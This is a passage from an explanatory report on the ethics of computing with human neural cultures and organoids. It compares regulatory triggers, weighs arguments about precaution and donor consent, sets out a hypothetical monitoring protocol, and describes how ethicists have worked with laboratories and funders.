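- **Features of the model**, such as biological complexity comparable to that of humans or protected animals.
- **Its environment**, for example a connection to a computer that lets it interact with surroundings, or transplantation into an animal embryo.
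- **The aims of the research**, such as reproducing responses to pain.

A warning sign would prompt closer ethical review, but wouldn't mean that the research was wrong or had to stop. The Council thinks new legislation would be premature and disproportionate today, though it wants the question kept under review.

Adding the research aims is sensible because a committee can assess them before any tissue exists. But the aims need interpretation. A team studying pain may want only the signals that carry it. In that case, the aim gives the committee a reason to ask what else the tissue might do.

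### Where the rules disagree

The three systems compared earlier under the theories of consciousness come out differently under these rules.

| Rule | *Pong* culture | Isolated cortical organoid | Looped assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem rule | Not met | Not met | Met only with a working brainstem or substitute |
| Extension of animal law (2021) | Outside | Outside, unless it has a discernible subplate | Inside if it has a discernible midbrain or thalamus |
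| Fetal-age limit | No fetal stage to compare it with | Six conditions once it resembles a 20-week brain | The same, but harder to judge |
| Warning signs | Environment | Few, unless unusually complex | Features and environment; also aims if it models pain |

Only the warning signs flag the *Pong* culture, because the other rules are mainly about anatomy, which a flat culture largely lacks. Even the warning signs may not cover it, since the Council's report is about "neural organoids and similar models" and stresses that such models organise themselves. Today's biological computers may therefore receive extra scrutiny only if the eventual framework includes flat tissue.

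An isolated organoid's age matters most under the fetal limit and hardly at all under the brainstem rule. Birch would treat even a very old cortical organoid as tissue that lacks the activation a brainstem would provide. He would have more reason for concern if an electrode array supplied that activation, even though the organoid's fetal age would stay the same.

The rules lead to different conclusions about the Stanford assembloid that models the pain pathway, even though it has no loop. The 2021 proposal would probably cover it because it includes tissue that models the thalamus, and the Nuffield Council would also notice its complexity and its connection with pain. The brainstem rule doesn't apply because the assembloid has no brainstem that regulates arousal. The Council also cites a 2025 model that joins cortical tissue to tissue from the midbrain and hindbrain. That model is closer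 to what Birch has in mind, but it lacks the long-range connections a brainstem would need to regulate a distant cortex.

Ethicists disagree about whether a closed loop is good or bad for the tissue. The Nuffield Council treats interaction with an environment as a possible warning sign. Koplin and Savulescu worry that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation, and suggest enriching the environment of cognitively advanced ones. Both could be right, since a loop might make sentience more likely and improve the life of a system that was already sentient.

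### Does precaution block useful work on no evidence?

Kagan and colleagues, in their 2023 survey of the technology, oppose "obstructive precautionary measures" that give too little weight to possible benefits, such as better models of brain disease, fewer animal experiments and computers that use less energy. They add that researchers may learn how to detect morally important properties only by developing these systems further. If so, a restriction could prolong the ignorance that people use to justify it. Kagan owns shares in Cortical Labs, but this doesn't weaken the argument.

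Kataoka and colleagues raise a similar concern that precaution also carries risks. Wrongly attributing consciousness could delay research that would help patients, who certainly can suffer, so wrongly denying consciousness is not the only serious mistake.

This is a strong argument against a general ban, which Birch also opposes. It is weaker against cheap precautions. A precaution is worth taking if

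pH > C,

where p is the probability that the system is sentient, H is the harm the precaution would prevent if it is, and C is the cost. Suppose p is 0.1% and H is 1,000 units, so the expected benefit is 1 unit. Dropping a redundant set of recordings might cost 0.1 units, which is worth it, but delaying a drug study by a year might cost 100. Nobody can supply precise numbers, and Birch expects committees to weigh the risks only in broad terms. The example still shows that a very low probability can justify some precautions without justifying others.

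Kagan and colleagues also want researchers to anticipate morally significant properties and respond as evidence appears. That approach is compatible with a trigger such as the brainstem rule, which places no new restrictions on today's cultures. The disagreement is sharper over the 2021 proposal because it deliberately accepts weak evidence. Birch and Browning reply that regulation doesn't have to stop research, and that few people think possible medical advances justify leaving animal experiments unregulated.

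### Does speculation distract from present problems?

*Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) argues that highly speculative discussion of consciousness overshadows more immediate issues. Researchers already combine organoids with AI models, which can help plan experiments, analyse the recordings or control the stimulation. An error at any of these stages could mislead drug research and eventually affect patients' treatment. Ethicists and committees have limited time, and discussing whether a culture might suffer leaves them less of it for these risks.

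The legal scholar Henry Greely has similar priorities. For now, he would improve the rules on donor consent and on the welfare of animals that receive organoid transplants, according to The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*. He worries, for example, that donors could lose trust in science if they learned that their cells had become part of a biocomputer.

This ordering seems right for today's flat cultures. Thinking about sentience is still useful, because some of the work overlaps with other parts of the assessment. A donor may want to know whether anyone has considered what her cells could become, and a committee that examines how software controls the stimulation is already looking at what happens to the tissue. A clear trigger for considering sentience could also save time by letting a committee deal quickly with systems that are far from meeting it.

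### Would animals suffer instead?

Kagan and colleagues appeal to the "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should use the entity with the lowest moral status that is suitable for the experiment. A mouse can suffer but a culture probably can't, so stricter rules meant to protect cultures from harm would cause harm if they led a company to test a drug on mice instead.

Birch wants organoid research to undergo the same kind of harm-benefit analysis as animal research, and he considers an automatic preference for animal research unjustified. Where organoids could replace a more harmful kind of animal experiment, he would even consider banning that kind of experiment.

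The comparison still depends on the number of organoids. Suppose each has a 2% chance of being sentient and, if it is, would suffer as much as a mouse in the same test. Replacing one mouse with ten organoids would cut the expected suffering to a fifth, but replacing it with 100 would double it. Organoid research also uses animals. The Nuffield Council reports that laboratories often grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumour cells, and that one mouse supplies enough for 64 to 192 organoids. A study with 640 organoids would therefore need about three to ten mice.

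The subsidiarity argument is also much stronger for drug testing than for computing. When a laboratory trains neurons to play *Doom*, the alternative is usually an ordinary computer chip, not a mouse. If the chip can do the job and has lower moral status than the neurons, the principle supports using the chip. Researchers could answer that they want to learn how living neurons process information, which a chip can't show them, but a customer who only wants cheaper computing can't give that reason.

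### Acting before an industry forms

Some people want rules early because a practice becomes harder to restrict once investors, workers and customers depend on it. Factory farming continues on an enormous scale although most people accept that animals can suffer. If cultured neurons became common in computers, a company that limited their stimulation for ethical reasons could lose business to one that didn't. Today such limits would affect only a few companies.

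The industry is already forming. FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids. The Nuffield Council reports that users don't have to disclose how they intend to use the organoids, and that private companies may lack the established ethics review that universities have.

The Council warns that a law written now could be disproportionate or soon out of date, but that if governments wait, a scandal could provoke a hasty law. It therefore wants the British government to prepare options it could adopt quickly. Birch and Browning also argued in 2021 for preparing the legal changes before the technology arrived, because regulation moves slowly.

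The argument from industry supports some measures much better than others. A ban on selling flat cultures would impose a definite burden for a very uncertain benefit. Requiring remote users to state their purpose and the stimulation they plan to use would impose little burden, and regulators would have a record, before the business grows, of what customers do to the tissue.

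## Where ethics should shape the experiment

Ethics committees mostly judge experiments that researchers have already designed. Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates discussed this problem at the Asilomar Conference in California in November 2025, and the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes such committees as reactive. By the time a committee sees a protocol, the team has chosen the cells, the training signal and the length of the experiment. Changing any of these can then take months, but it might take only an afternoon at the planning stage.

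Some precautions barely hinder a study, while others would prevent researchers from answering their question. Which effect a precaution has often depends on what they want to find out.

### Does the study need living human neurons?

Enthusiasts for biological computing often point to what whole brains can do. Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai (2022), in *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, write that a cat's brain holds 1,000 times as much data as an average iPad. Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) adds that neurons store and process information in the same tissue and use far less energy than AI hardware, and that human neurons form more complex circuits than those of other animals. But no neural culture or organoid has come close to matching a brain. Sceptics at the Asilomar meeting wondered whether biocomputing was a technology in search of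 applications, and the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca complained to Zimmer (2025) about start-ups' big claims.

Researchers who want to know how living neurons learn can't use a chip instead, but they may be able to use mouse neurons. Human and mouse cultures both improved at *Pong*, and the human cultures finished only slightly ahead. Using mouse neurons would remove the question of donor consent, but it would not obviously make the culture less likely to feel anything, since mice can suffer too. If the laboratory takes neurons from embryos, as the DishBrain team did, it has to kill mice to get them. Using a mouse stem cell line would avoid most of that killing.

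The easiest precaution is to rehearse the experiment without neurons. The laboratory first runs the whole loop with software in place of the cells, as Buntz did with the *Doom* code, and then with a dish that contains only fluid. A few days with the fluid-only dish can expose technical faults, like the one the DishBrain team found in its pilots, before any tissue goes through sessions that the laboratory would have to discard.

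### What the donor agreed to

In July 2026, a group of researchers argued in *Nature* that many people whose cells could end up in biocomputers have never knowingly agreed to it. Donors usually give broad consent, which allows laboratories to use a sample in studies not yet planned. According to Exame's account of the argument, consent forms rarely mention computing, engineering or commercial products, and someone who gives tissue for cancer research may not imagine such uses. The group considers this lack of informed consent a more immediate problem than whether organoids could become conscious.

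The researchers propose three options, which Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* lists in order of preference:

1. Create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that isn't possible, ask earlier donors to renew their consent.
3. If neither is feasible, let an independent ethics committee decide whether researchers may use the existing cells.

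Their main precedent is the case of the Havasupai, a Native American people. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for diabetes research, and years later learned that researchers had also used it to study ancestry and mental illness. The dispute went to court. The parallel is imperfect, because those studies produced findings about the donors' own community, whereas a biocomputer normally reveals nothing about the person whose cells it contains. But people can reasonably object to a project that does them no harm. Participants at Asilomar thought that some donors might object on religious or moral grounds to "artificial life" or to human-machine hybrids. The human cells in DishBrain included lines from the foreskin of newborns, who could not consent.

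Creating new cell lines with the donor's explicit consent is fairly practical. Specialist laboratories can buy kits for reprogramming cells, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the work as technically challenging and time-consuming. Once a line exists, its cells keep dividing, so one well-informed donor could supply many laboratories for years. However, a new line may behave differently from older ones, which makes results harder to compare. A laboratory can check for differences by running the same experiment once on a new line and an older one.

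Renewed consent is harder to get because researchers can't trace some donors, and others would rather not hear from a laboratory again. The evidence on what donors want is also mixed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a 2017 British public dialogue in which some participants thought repeated or itemised consent could put them off donating. In a European exercise, most participants wanted at least some restrictions on broad consent. Henry Greely, in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, says that particularly controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent". Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* raises the question of whether donors should be told whenever new techniques allow laboratories to make more complex tissue from their cells.

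A tiered consent form would address much of this without repeated contact. Donors could separately accept or refuse flat cultures, organoids, assembloids, transplantation into animals and commercial computing. Forms written ten years ago probably didn't anticipate commercial computing, so the form should also ask what to do about uses it doesn't list. It should define the tiers by purpose as well as by tissue, because the same machine can test a drug or play *Doom*, and a donor may welcome only the first. Some donors also want to be able to withdraw, so the form should explain that withdrawal can stop a laboratory from growing new cultures but can't undo past experiments.

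The Asilomar participants did not agree on how specific a donor's consent should be. Even perfect consent would settle only what the laboratory owes the donor, because donors can't consent on the tissue's behalf to anything it might feel.

### Which cells and regions to include

An experiment in which tissue plays a game doesn't need a brainstem or neurons that detect damage, so researchers can leave them out without weakening the study. They can't do this when studying chronic pain or sleep, because that research depends on such tissue.

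Researchers who need a pain pathway can leave out the regions that make pain unpleasant. In Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo says people may assume the four-part Stanford assembloid suffers just because it has a pain pathway, but that there is no suffering without the circuitry for emotional aversion. Her conclusion is reasonable on theories that tie suffering to particular brain circuits, but it would not reassure a supporter of integrated information theory.

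A team should be able to explain why its experiment needs connections between the thalamus and the cortex. The Asilomar Conference report gives the lack of these connections as a main reason for thinking that current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. Hoppe and colleagues note that laboratories have already fused thalamic and cortical organoids and seen them send fibres to each other. Building such an assembloid removes one of the usual grounds for reassurance.

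Hoppe and colleagues would rank tissue on a continuum of moral significance and review the more complex kinds more strictly. They put loosely organised organoids near the bottom, then organoids that model a single brain region, then assembloids. Above these they place "connectoids", organoids that researchers grow separately but allow to connect through long fibres. The ranking is useful for deciding where a committee should spend its time, but it is weaker as a guide to sentience because each added cell type or connection moves tissue up the ranking, and theories of consciousness differ on which additions matter.

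Sometimes a laboratory can get better performance without making the tissue more complex. The Braille study gained accuracy by combining the responses of three organoids that never exchanged a signal. An engineer who wants accuracy can often record from more organoids instead of fusing them. This uses more tissue, so more organoids would suffer if a single one could. It also doesn't help a researcher studying how regions influence one another.

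### Noise, silence, patterns or dopamine

Nobody knows whether the noise after a miss in DishBrain is unpleasant for a culture, so the obvious precaution is to try an alternative. The team had already tested silence for scientific reasons. In the averages that Habibollahi and colleagues reported, silence kept about 73% of the standard feedback's advantage over no feedback in hits per miss.

In the original follow-up, only the standard feedback produced a significant improvement during a session. Silence would therefore be good enough for a study of how stimulation organises activity, but would probably not work for a study of learning. It may not be kinder either, given the worry that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation.

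A more promising proposal is to use less noise. The noise after a miss lasted 40 times as long as the signal after a hit, and its pulses had twice the voltage of those that showed the ball's position. A pilot could compare the original four seconds with two seconds, one second and half a second, and the main study could use the shortest duration that still worked. If a culture missed 60 times in a session, cutting the noise from four seconds to one would reduce its total exposure from four minutes to one. The pilot would also be scientifically useful, because it would show how the effect depends on how long the noise lasts.

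One control experiment is scientifically valuable but raises an ethical concern. Researchers replay one culture's feedback to a second culture, which receives the same noise but can't affect it. In animals, shocks they can't escape tend to be more harmful than equal shocks they can. An ethicist might therefore want to omit this control, but if omitting it would force other laboratories to repeat the whole experiment, it is better to run it once, with as few cultures as the statistics allow.

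Other published methods avoid noise. In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained cultures of rat neurons by stimulating them at regular intervals and stopping as soon as the desired response appeared. This works for a single response, but is hard to use in a game where the pulses also show where the ball is. In the cart-pole study, an algorithm chose which neurons in the organoid to stimulate when its performance fell. But such an algorithm may find stimulation patterns that no ethicist or committee has considered. A laboratory can write fixed limits into the software for the voltage, rate and total number of pulses. These limits make training little less effective unless the best patterns lie outside them.

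Dopamine contributes more to wanting than to pleasure, so training an organoid with it doesn't guarantee that the organoid enjoys anything. It may therefore be less humane than its reputation as a reward suggests. FinalSpark has described equipment that uses light to release dopamine near its organoids, though nobody has shown convincingly that this teaches them a task. One reason to prefer noise is that it may work without any system for good and bad feelings. A laboratory that built dopamine-producing tissue into an assembloid to make rewards work better would be adding part of the system that motivates animals.

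### Training time and monitoring

A limit on session length would not have hindered DishBrain, because its cultures seemed to start over in each twenty-minute session. But useful training may take far longer. According to ScienceBlog, the toxicologist Thomas Hartung thinks a biocomputer that truly learns might need years of training, as a child does. Tissue can already last that long. Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* that an international team has kept human brain organoids for five years to study how they age.

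In a longer experiment, a culture that can suffer will suffer for longer, and older tissue may be more likely to be able to suffer. If that probability does rise with age, a year of training carries more than four times the expected harm of three months. A laboratory can set an age at which it ends the experiment or asks for a new review. A review date would still allow studies of long-term memory, which a short limit would make impossible.

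The Asilomar participants suggested that researchers could compare organoids with simple animals that show evident sentience. Researchers could also look for sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli, or signs that the tissue represents its own internal state, and agree in advance which combinations of size, complexity and function should lead to mandatory review. The criteria for oscillations and responses to stimuli are currently too easy to meet, because ten-month-old organoids have already shown regular oscillations and any working culture responds to stimulation. Both need numerical thresholds before a committee can use them.

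Monitoring also takes time on the array. Measuring PCI in a culture as Colombi and colleagues did takes 20 minutes, more than a fifth of the longest testing session that DishBrain cultures tolerated. A monthly measurement would be a minor burden. Researchers have used PCI on cultures to study the measure itself, but using it to protect the tissue is still a proposal.

Recording the stimulation takes little extra work, since the software generates every pulse. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also wants British institutions to log each organoid project and researchers to update the entry when their plans change. That would help with experiments that gradually become more ambitious.

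### When to stop and how to end the culture

A stopping rule should end the experiment when the result is clear, as well as when warning signs appear. If the result is clear after ten cultures, training another ten needlessly exposes them to possible harm. But a team that checks its results during the experiment will find more false effects. Five evenly spaced checks, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, raise the overall chance to about 14%. Researchers running clinical trials solve this by fixing the number of checks beforehand and requiring stronger evidence at each one. The same method would work here and requires only some planning.

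If a warning sign appears, the laboratory should stop the training signal, keep feeding the tissue and continue recording. Destroying the culture at once would be the worst response, because it would remove the evidence and might kill the being the rule was meant to protect.

The laboratory eventually has to end every culture. Participants at Asilomar asked how to think about creating and destroying neural tissue just for computing, but did not answer the question. It is difficult partly because, on a hedonist view, ending a culture painlessly harms it only if it would otherwise have had good experiences, and nobody knows whether it would.

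It is easier to decide how to end a culture. Neurons that run out of oxygen or glucose can release glutamate, which makes their neighbours fire, so a culture may fire abnormally before it dies if the laboratory just stops feeding it. The laboratory could instead take a few minutes to block firing with a drug and check on the array that the spikes have stopped before preserving or destroying the tissue. This might spoil an analysis of which genes were active at the end of training, in which case rapid freezing would be better. The consent form could also ask donors if they have any wishes about disposal, since some see an organoid as an extension of themselves.

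### What the precautions cost

| Precaution | What the study loses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the loop without neurons | A few days | In use |
| Ask donors explicitly about biocomputing | Little with new cell lines, much with old ones | Proposed |
| Leave out pain pathways and brainstem tissue | Nothing for a game; everything for pain or sleep research | In use for game-playing cultures |
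| Read separate organoids instead of fusing them | Nothing for many computing tasks; everything for research on connections | Used for Braille |
| Use the shortest noise that works | The time for a pilot | Proposed |
| Replace noise with silence | Probably the learning effect | Tested as a control |
| Limit in software what an algorithm may deliver | Little, unless the best patterns lie outside the limits | Proposed to protect the tissue |
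| End or review the experiment at a set age | Nothing for short sessions; a strict end date rules out work on long-term memory | Proposed |
| Block firing before ending the culture | Minutes, and possibly some genetic data | Proposed |

### An illustrative protocol

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether tissue learns to balance a simulated pole better when it contains two connected brain regions. The protocol below is an example, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

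1. **Before growing any tissue**, the team writes down its measures, its thresholds and what it will do if they change, and gives the document to outside reviewers. The donor has agreed to flat cultures, organoids and assembloids.
2. **Flat cultures.** The team trains 60 cortical cultures for four weeks and takes two measurements of each, before and after. The first uses electrodes to measure how complex the response to a pulse is. The second uses calcium imaging over a whole day to look for slow alternation between two lasting patterns of activity, a crude relative of sleeping and waking. The threshold for each measure is the rise that only three of the 60 cultures exceed.
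3. **Organoids.** The team trains 20 cortical organoids and keeps 20 more of the same age untrained. If both groups change equally, the cause is probably growth and not training. The team also gives a few untrained organoids a drug known to change each measure, to make sure that the method could detect a rise.
4. **The decision.** If no trained organoid passes either threshold, the team goes on to assembloids of cortex and thalamus and repeats the measurements. If an organoid passes one, the team measures it again and continues. If the same organoid passes both, the team stops its training signal and sends the plan for the assembloids to the outside reviewers.
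5. **A fixed limit.** Whatever the measurements show, the team asks for review before it adds brainstem tissue, neurons that detect damage, or a device that regulates arousal.

The thresholds apply to changes within each piece of tissue because raw scores from different kinds of tissue aren't comparable. The two measures use different equipment and cover different timescales, so a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

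The thresholds are set so that an organoid that behaves like a flat culture has a 5% chance of passing each one. If the measures are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 20 such organoids passes both is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. If passing either threshold were enough to trigger a review, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

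Suppose that 1,000 laboratories run this protocol, that sentience has begun in the organoids of ten of them, and that each measure would detect it 80% of the time.

| When the team calls in reviewers | False alarms in 990 laboratories | Cases caught out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures change, and they are independent | 48 | 6.4 |
| Both measures change, but they always change together | 635 | 8 |
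| Either measure changes | 863 | 9.6 |

If a review takes eight weeks, the first rule delays work by about 435 weeks across all the laboratories, including the time spent on reviews that turn out to be justified. Suppose that after a missed case, the next stage trains 40 assembloids for an hour a day over 100 days. Each missed case would then mean 4,000 hours of training for something that might be suffering. If review always prevents this, the first rule avoids 25,600 hours of such training, or about 60 for each week of delay. Switching to the last rule would avoid another 12,800 hours, but only about two for each extra week of delay.

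Requiring both measures comes out better on those figures, but the result depends on how much harm a delay does. Eight weeks may matter little to a company that wants cheaper computing but a lot to a group testing a drug. A false alarm can also do harm if the press reports it as the discovery of a sentient organoid, so the laboratory should announce only that two measurements have changed. If the tests miss a problem, other laboratories may copy the design because it appears to have passed.

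Requiring a second pair of positive results a week later would remove nearly all false alarms if errors are random from week to week. But it would also reduce the number of cases caught from 6.4 to 4.1, and it wouldn't remove false alarms caused by a repeating error, such as a faulty electrode.

### Looking for the threshold without crossing it

To find out where sentience begins in neural tissue, researchers may have to build tissue both below and above that threshold, and the tissue above it could suffer. Better thresholds can't remove this problem from the protocol.

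One reason to go step by step is that nobody can work out by reflection alone where worrying capacities would emerge. Kagan and colleagues want to coordinate experiments on systems from the single cell to the whole organism, and to learn where proposed markers of such capacities do not appear as well as where they do. Small steps limit how far a laboratory can go past that point before it measures again. A step at which no markers appear is also useful, because researchers can then use that kind of tissue with more confidence. The Asilomar participants thought that uncertainty counts against premature prohibition, but added that nobody can be confident that worrying capacities will never emerge.

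Opponents can reply that this assumes the laboratory will notice when its tissue becomes sentient. In the example, requiring both measures detects sentience in 64% of cases at each step. If the misses are independent, the chance of failing to notice is 36% after one step past the start of sentience, 13% after two and about 5% after three. But if the measures don't track sentience in this kind of tissue, the laboratory will never notice, however small its steps. It would then have created sentient tissue without learning where sentience begins, and only that knowledge could have justified the risk.

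Researchers also can't always proceed in small steps. An assembloid either has a working brainstem or it doesn't, and adding one could change several things at once. When the steps are small, each new system looks so much like the last that rejecting it seems arbitrary. And once a laboratory publishes its method, others can build on it without repeating the safeguards.

Stopping short also has problems. People who don't know where the line is can't be sure they have stopped before it. A very cautious limit might rule out harmless work on brain disease, and a limit in one country may just move the work to another. Greely told Undark (2026) that many of the most troubling scenarios are a long way off and that some may never arise. If he is right, today's steps carry little risk, but a ban on tissue that nobody can yet build would also do little harm.

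Researchers can get some of the same knowledge in safer ways. They can test measures of consciousness in people who undergo anaesthesia, both while they are conscious and while they are not, without creating a new being. With tissue, they can make reversible changes. They can add the chemicals that a brainstem would supply, measure the response for an hour and wash them out, as researchers have already done with carbachol. If the cortical tissue responds unexpectedly, they have learned something about brainstem input without building a permanent source of it. This still creates some risk during that hour, but far less than an assembloid that lives for a year.

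Supporters of the next step should have to show that it would answer a question that can't be answered by studying people or animals or by doing reversible experiments, and that their measures have worked where the results could be checked independently. They should also name a result that would make them stop. Those who oppose the step should have to say which feature of the tissue justifies the limit, what research it would prevent, and what evidence would persuade them to move it. A laboratory studying how the thalamus changes learning in the cortex might meet the requirements for supporters. A company that only wants more computing power probably couldn't, because it can add separate organoids or buy another chip.

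## How neuroscientists and ethicists work together

Someone has to judge whether a laboratory has met conditions like these. The researchers know the tissue best but want the experiment to go ahead, and an ethics committee, which has no stake in the result, usually sees the plan late. Neuroscientists and ethicists have therefore tried several other ways of working together, which differ mainly in who sets the questions and who can stop an experiment.

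| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | What ethicists can change | Who can stop the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist embedded in the project | The team and the ethicist | The design, while changes are still cheap | The head of the laboratory |
| Paper written with a company | The authors | The published argument | The company |
| Ethics research that a funder requires | The applicants, within the funder's terms | The proposal and later the project | The laboratory, or the funder by withholding money |
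| Working group outside the project | The group or whoever convened it | Guidance that others may adopt | Nobody in the group |
| Ethics committee | The institution or the law | The conditions of approval | The committee |

Of the options in this table, only the committee can refuse permission. However, an ethicist without that power may achieve more than the committee if she is present when the team chooses its training signal.

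### Embedded ethics

In embedded ethics, ethicists work inside a research project from its start and feed their findings back into it. The main plan for doing this in biological computing comes from a group centred on Johns Hopkins University that coined the term "organoid intelligence". In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) propose growing organoids of about ten million cells, connecting them to sensors and output devices, and training them. An ethics team would identify, discuss and analyse issues as they come up.

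The group published the plan alongside *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (2023), a one-page statement by 43 participants in a February 2022 online workshop. The participants call for "stringent, ongoing discussions" that include all relevant stakeholders and take account of public values. They also want researchers to watch for any form of consciousness in organoids and safeguard against it. The declaration doesn't use the term "embedded ethics" or set out a procedure for the discussions.

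Smirnova and colleagues expect the ethical problems to grow as the science succeeds. They call this the Greely Dilemma, after Henry Greely. Researchers use organoids partly because they can't ethically experiment on a living person's brain, but the more an organoid resembles one, the more the same objection applies to it.

To see how the cycle could work, suppose a team with a machine that keeps cultures alive for months wants to leave a game running overnight.

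1. **Identifying the issue.** At the weekly meeting, the ethicist asks what happens if a culture plays badly all night. An engineer works it out. With three misses a minute and four seconds of random stimulation after each, the culture would receive 96 minutes of random stimulation in eight hours, with nobody watching.
2. **Analysing it.** Nobody knows whether the stimulation is unpleasant, so the ethicist asks what the team would lose by using less. The neuroscientists think that most of any learning will happen in the first hour.
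3. **Feeding it back.** The ethicist proposes in writing a limit of ten minutes of random stimulation a night. The team must either accept it or record its reasons for refusing.
4. **Changing the research.** The engineer writes the limit into the software. Two weeks later the team checks whether the cultures still learn. If they don't, the team discusses the limit again with better information.

Any benefit to the tissue depends on the fourth step, which is the vaguest part of the Johns Hopkins plan. Smirnova and colleagues expect ethicists and the public to inform the research but don't explain who decides when a researcher disagrees with either group.

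They also acknowledge that embedding ethicists provides no way of finding out what the public values. They therefore propose a loop with three groups. Researchers describe a specific application, ethicists analyse it using theoretical principles, and members of the public evaluate it from their own moral perspectives. The public would include people the technology could especially affect, such as advocates for neurodiversity. A public panel couldn't meet about every overnight run, but it could consider the policy on such runs, for instance whether unattended training is as acceptable for a game as for research on dementia.

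The public may also object to something the ethicist hasn't considered. Smirnova and colleagues point out that policies for reducing harm often fail to win over people who object out of moral conviction. Limiting the noise to ten minutes will not change the mind of someone who thinks that growing human-like brain tissue for computing offends human dignity.

### What ethicists have changed in laboratories

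According to Quanta Magazine's *An Ethical Future for Brain Organoids Takes Shape* (2020), the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof began working with research groups at Harvard's Wyss Institute in 2006, including one that grows organoids. She had an office on the laboratory floor, went to the investigators' weekly meetings and studied their experimental designs. Lunshof told the magazine that the approach works. She is well placed to know, but she was assessing her own work, and the article includes no comparison with similar groups that had no ethicist.

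Researchers have studied such placements more systematically in other fields. In the 2000s Erik Fisher spent nearly three years in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked its members about a decision they were making: what the opportunity was, what considerations mattered, what the alternatives were and what might follow. He reported that these conversations led them to change some of their experimental and safety practices. Fisher then led a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which placed doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in several countries, typically for 12 weeks each. The students also reported changes, some in the research and others in how scientists thought about it. But the laboratories had agreed to take part, and the visitors who prompted the changes also recorded them.

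A collaboration in synthetic biology was less successful. From 2006, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led a team inside a large, publicly funded American research centre, where it was supposed to work with the biologists as an equal partner. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), he and Gaymon Bennett describe an experiment that largely failed. The biologists seldom saw a reason to change how they worked, and the anthropologists had no authority to make them.

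None of these studies involved computers with living neurons. They make it plausible that an ethicist could change such research, but they are not evidence that one has.

A randomized trial could test whether working with an ethicist changes how laboratories run their experiments. Suppose 12 laboratories want an ethicist, and a coordinator draws lots to decide which six get one this year and which six wait until next year. Reviewers who don't know which laboratories had an ethicist could then compare the protocols, counting the cultures each laboratory used, adding up the random stimulation, and checking whether the team had a stopping rule and followed it. Counting meetings or asking scientists whether they found the conversations useful would be easier, but would reveal little about what happened to the tissue. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the ethicists'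 changes were the right ones.

### Ethics as a condition of funding

Researchers can ignore a colleague's advice more easily than a funder's conditions. In September 2024, the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science outside medicine, announced $14 million for research on organoid intelligence (Jean-Charles, 2024, in *CCC Weekly Computing News*). Each of seven teams received $2 million for its whole project. The foundation's *NSF invests $14M in bioengineered systems and ethical biocomputing research* gives no figure for the ethics work, although it could suggest that this was a fund for ethics. Some of the projects don't use neural tissue. The team at Notre Dame is building networks of heart muscle cells, and the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is working with liver organoids.

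The foundation did require more than a paragraph about ethics, however. Under the call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI-2024/25)*, every application had to include:

- a plan for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications, with its own research questions and measurable criteria for success;
- scholars of those subjects as active collaborators, who would help shape the research throughout the project;
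- expertise from the social, behavioural or economic sciences within the project's leadership;
- an ethical justification of the project, with reasons for choosing the particular cell lines and a plan for reducing the risks of that choice.

The foundation also returned without review any proposal to use human embryonic stem cells or to combine human and animal material in a chimera. This was its firmest rule, and it was unrelated to what the tissue might feel.

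The leadership requirement could matter a great deal, because a project's leaders usually have some control over its budget and a visiting ethicist does not. But an economist who had never thought about sentience could apparently meet this requirement. The requirement for collaborators is better targeted, though the foundation asked that they help shape the research and did not ask applicants to let them halt it.

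Bioethics appears in the foundation's short summaries of only the Michigan and Harvard projects. The other five teams had to meet the same conditions, so readers can infer little about their work from the omission. Readers will need the teams' published protocols to tell whether an ethicist changed an experiment. Because all seven teams had to meet the requirement, comparing them won't reveal much about its effect.

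A funder's conditions also apply only to the researchers it funds. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes American regulation of organoid research as having two tracks, because private funding and permissive state laws allow work that federal agencies won't support.

### Cortical Labs and its ethicists

Cortical Labs pays for much of its own research, and it has worked with ethicists more visibly than most companies in the field. *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?*, Science in Public's press release for the 2023 survey of the technology, presents the survey as a partnership between the inventors of DishBrain and an international team of ethicists. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, was the lead author. The other five authors worked at universities and research institutes in Australia, Singapore, Japan and Britain.

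Kagan declared in both the Johns Hopkins plan and the Baltimore Declaration that he is an employee and shareholder of Cortical Labs and an inventor on related patents. Seven of the Declaration's 43 authors reported jobs, patents, shares or consulting work connected with companies that have a stake in such tissue.

Kagan also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for testing markers jointly, the proposal for a shared vocabulary, and the Asia Pacific neuroethics working group's recommendations, published in *Ethics and regulation of human brain organoid research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2025). That makes at least six documents on how to think about or govern this research with an author from the same company. The researchers who know the technology best can be expected to help write such documents. But if all six agreed on something, a committee shouldn't treat them as six independent opinions.

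Critics of this kind of partnership worry that the ethicists come to depend on the company. An ethicist who needs a company's data, access or money has a reason to avoid conclusions that would end the relationship. This can influence even an honest ethicist, who might write several good papers on how to detect sentience in a product without ever asking whether the company should sell it.

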